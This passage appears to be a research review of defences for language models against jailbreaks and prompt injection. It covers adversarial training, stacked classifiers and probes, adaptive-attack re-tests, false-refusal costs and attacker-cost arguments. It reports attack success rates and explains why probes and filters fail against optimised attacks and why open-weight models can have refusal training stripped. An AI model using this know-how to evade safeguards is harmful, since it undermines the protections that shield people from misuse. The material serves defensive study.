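Attacks designed for the older Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 did much better. The strongest succeeded 53.6% of the time through an email tool that had been part of the training, and 94.6% of the time through a calendar tool that had not. The same method had succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0 with either tool, so the training helped much more against this attack with the tool it had covered. But the success rates of the two other attacks fell by more percentage points with the calendar tool. Unlike adversarial training for images, the training didn't noticeably reduce the model's general abilities.

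Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a first part f, which turns the prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns them into an answer. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

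where y is a safe answer and ỹ a harmful one. The loss L is low for an answer the model is likely to give. The attack looks for a change δ that makes the harmful answer more likely and the safe one less likely, and training pushes the other way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used this method with a limit r of 6.0 and 16 attack steps.

This makes both the gradient and the perturbation budget available again, but the budget doesn't correspond to any set of prompts. Some changes within the budget may be impossible to produce with text, and a cleverly worded prompt may cause a change that exceeds it.

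### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. The defences included special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

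The three defences that train on attacks did no better than the rest, and attacks against them succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks collected in advance. For images, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given lasting robustness. Of the four filters, three let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth 71%.

They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the attackers together succeeded on all of them. An automated test that fails to break a language model's defence is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works than it would be for an image classifier.

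In their main experiments, Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself. They report that their attacks also got past combined filters, but the study mostly shows that the components are weak and doesn't measure what combining them adds.

### Do different safeguards miss different attacks?

Alotaibi and Ahmed addressed that question in August 2026 by treating a stack of safeguards as an ensemble of detectors. Suppose a prompt gets past one safeguard with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. If both receive the same prompt, it gets past both with probability

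$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard lets through half of all attacks, independent failures (ρ = 0) would leave 25%. A correlation of 0.6 would leave 40%, and a perfect correlation 50%, so the second safeguard would add nothing. A second safeguard helps whenever it stops something the first one lets through, but correlation reduces the gain.

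The formula requires both safeguards to receive the same prompt. If an attacker instead writes a new prompt for each safeguard, the test shows which harmful requests can get past each one. Neither kind of test predicts how well the whole stack will resist attacks, partly because some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured the overlap in the requests that got past each safeguard, the overlap when the safeguards received the same prompts, and the success of attacks on the whole stack.

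They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak built-in protection:

- a guard model, which is a separate network that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that use Vicuna's activations
- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for odd tokens
- an instruction that encourages refusal
- a voting method that runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt

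An automated search, adapted to each safeguard, ran three times for each of 100 harmful requests. This attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 3% with the guard model and 65% with the voting method. With each of the other five safeguards, it succeeded between 72% and 75% of the time.

The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so their failures were far from independent. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair was clearly above that. Differences in how easy it is to get harmful requests answered accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The correlations are little evidence of which mechanisms share a weakness, because attacking a safeguard that stops nothing is almost the same as attacking the bare model again.

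Four of the seven safeguards each let at least 770 of the 800 shared attack prompts through unchanged. One of the four was a probe that blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts optimised to evade it.

The table shows attack success against each full stack of safeguards. In the prediction, a request counts as a success only if separate attacks got it past each safeguard in the stack.

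| Stack | Strongest safeguard alone | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text and odd-token filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and refusal instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token filter and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, but the stack of six safeguards beat its strongest member by about 7 points. Attacks succeeded against the stack 57% of the time. If the six safeguards had failed independently, the rate would have been 14%, the product of their separate rates.

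Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards. Much of it could be chance, because an attack that works in one run may fail in the next. By the formula above, two runs against the model with no safeguards, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only 67% of requests. That is close to the prediction for three of the four pairs. Combining separate test results can therefore make a stack of safeguards look helpful even if it has no effect.

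The interactions are clearer for harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the model refused 8 without safeguards, 26 with the guard model alone and 83 with the guard model and six other safeguards. For 23 of those 83, no safeguard had caused a refusal on its own. Adding the six safeguards more than tripled false refusals, with no measurable gain in security.

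The 3% success rate against the guard model also depended on the attack. A second method, in which a language model rewrites the prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many attempts. On Llama-2, a model with stronger built-in protection, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the stack of six safeguards and 5.3% of the time against the best single safeguard in it. Both models are small and several years old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

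### What layers add in commercial systems

Commercial systems usually combine a trained model with classifiers that can block a prompt or an answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The system could also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together.

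To reduce computation, they next had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check is a probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Paid attackers tested each system, and the table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

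| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

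The first system's rate implies about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so some improvement is likely. The comparison isn't exact, because the protected models, test questions and payments to attackers also changed.

Layering didn't cause the sharp rise in refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed saw. In their stack, any safeguard could block a request, so false alarms accumulated. In Anthropic's final system, an alarm from the probe only triggers the second check, which averages the two scores:

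$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A confident "harmless" from the classifier can thus cancel a false alarm from the probe.

The probe and the classifier also seem to make fairly different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, they agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and together they missed fewer attacks than either alone. Those attacks weren't designed to beat this pair, and the probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study failed completely once an attack targeted it. But that attacker could see the probe's score for every candidate prompt, whereas Anthropic's customers don't have access to the model's activations. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, people found the single vulnerability in the table.

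A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests affected by Anthropic's safeguards, reports that the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

To defend against prompt injection, Shi and colleagues followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, attacks on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. On the older Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had reduced attack success to 10.8%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the warning, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell how much the training added. The warning can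 also interfere when a user wants the model to share private information. Nasr and colleagues later beat two other instruction-based defences more than 95% of the time.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in 2026, show a smaller gain. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, prompt injection succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

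### The case for raising an attacker's cost

In white-box tests of image classifiers, attackers can experiment on the system as much as they like. Someone attacking a commercial language model has to send queries to the company that runs it, and the company can limit queries, close suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses it discovers. A layer of defence that only slows an attacker down would add little protection in a white-box test, but it gives the company more time to take these measures.

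Even a low success rate can be enough if an attacker can keep trying. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 on average. If the model's developer closed each account after ten attempts, the attacker would need seven or eight accounts.

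*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a company could estimate risk from the time attackers need to get past its safeguards. Hired attackers first record how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Their accounts stay open, but the company adds time for each ban they would have received, based on a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account. It then compares the total with how much time the model would save a malicious user and how long such people are willing to spend.

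For example, suppose getting the answers takes 30 hours of attacks and results in three bans, each of which adds 20 hours, for a total of 90 hours. If the answers would save only 40 hours of other work, the attack isn't worth the effort, even though it always succeeds eventually.

This calculation fails if one person finds a jailbreak and everyone else can copy it. Clymer and colleagues therefore include daily updates to the safeguards and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. According to *Rapid Response* (2024), such repairs are enough only if the company spots new jailbreaks and fixes them quickly, and a few successful attacks before the fix would not cause serious harm. The last condition may not hold for the most dangerous kinds of help.

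There is some evidence that jailbreaking language models now takes more effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on the first system, and more than 7 hours on the second. The institute links the improvement to added layers of defence, including better training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs, but the comparison can't separate their effects. It found such jailbreaks in every system it tested, so none of them had worst-case robustness.

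The cost of breaking a model's safeguards also varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

Closing attackers' accounts helps less against prompt injection, because the harmful text reaches the model through the victim's account. An attacker can also reuse one successful text against many people, spreading the cost of creating it over many attacks. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash when the model had no added defences.

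None of these controls protect a model whose weights anyone can download, and the white-box assumption is realistic for such a model. Users can cheaply remove its refusal training, switch off any classifiers and experiment in private, and the developer can't repair copies that others already have.
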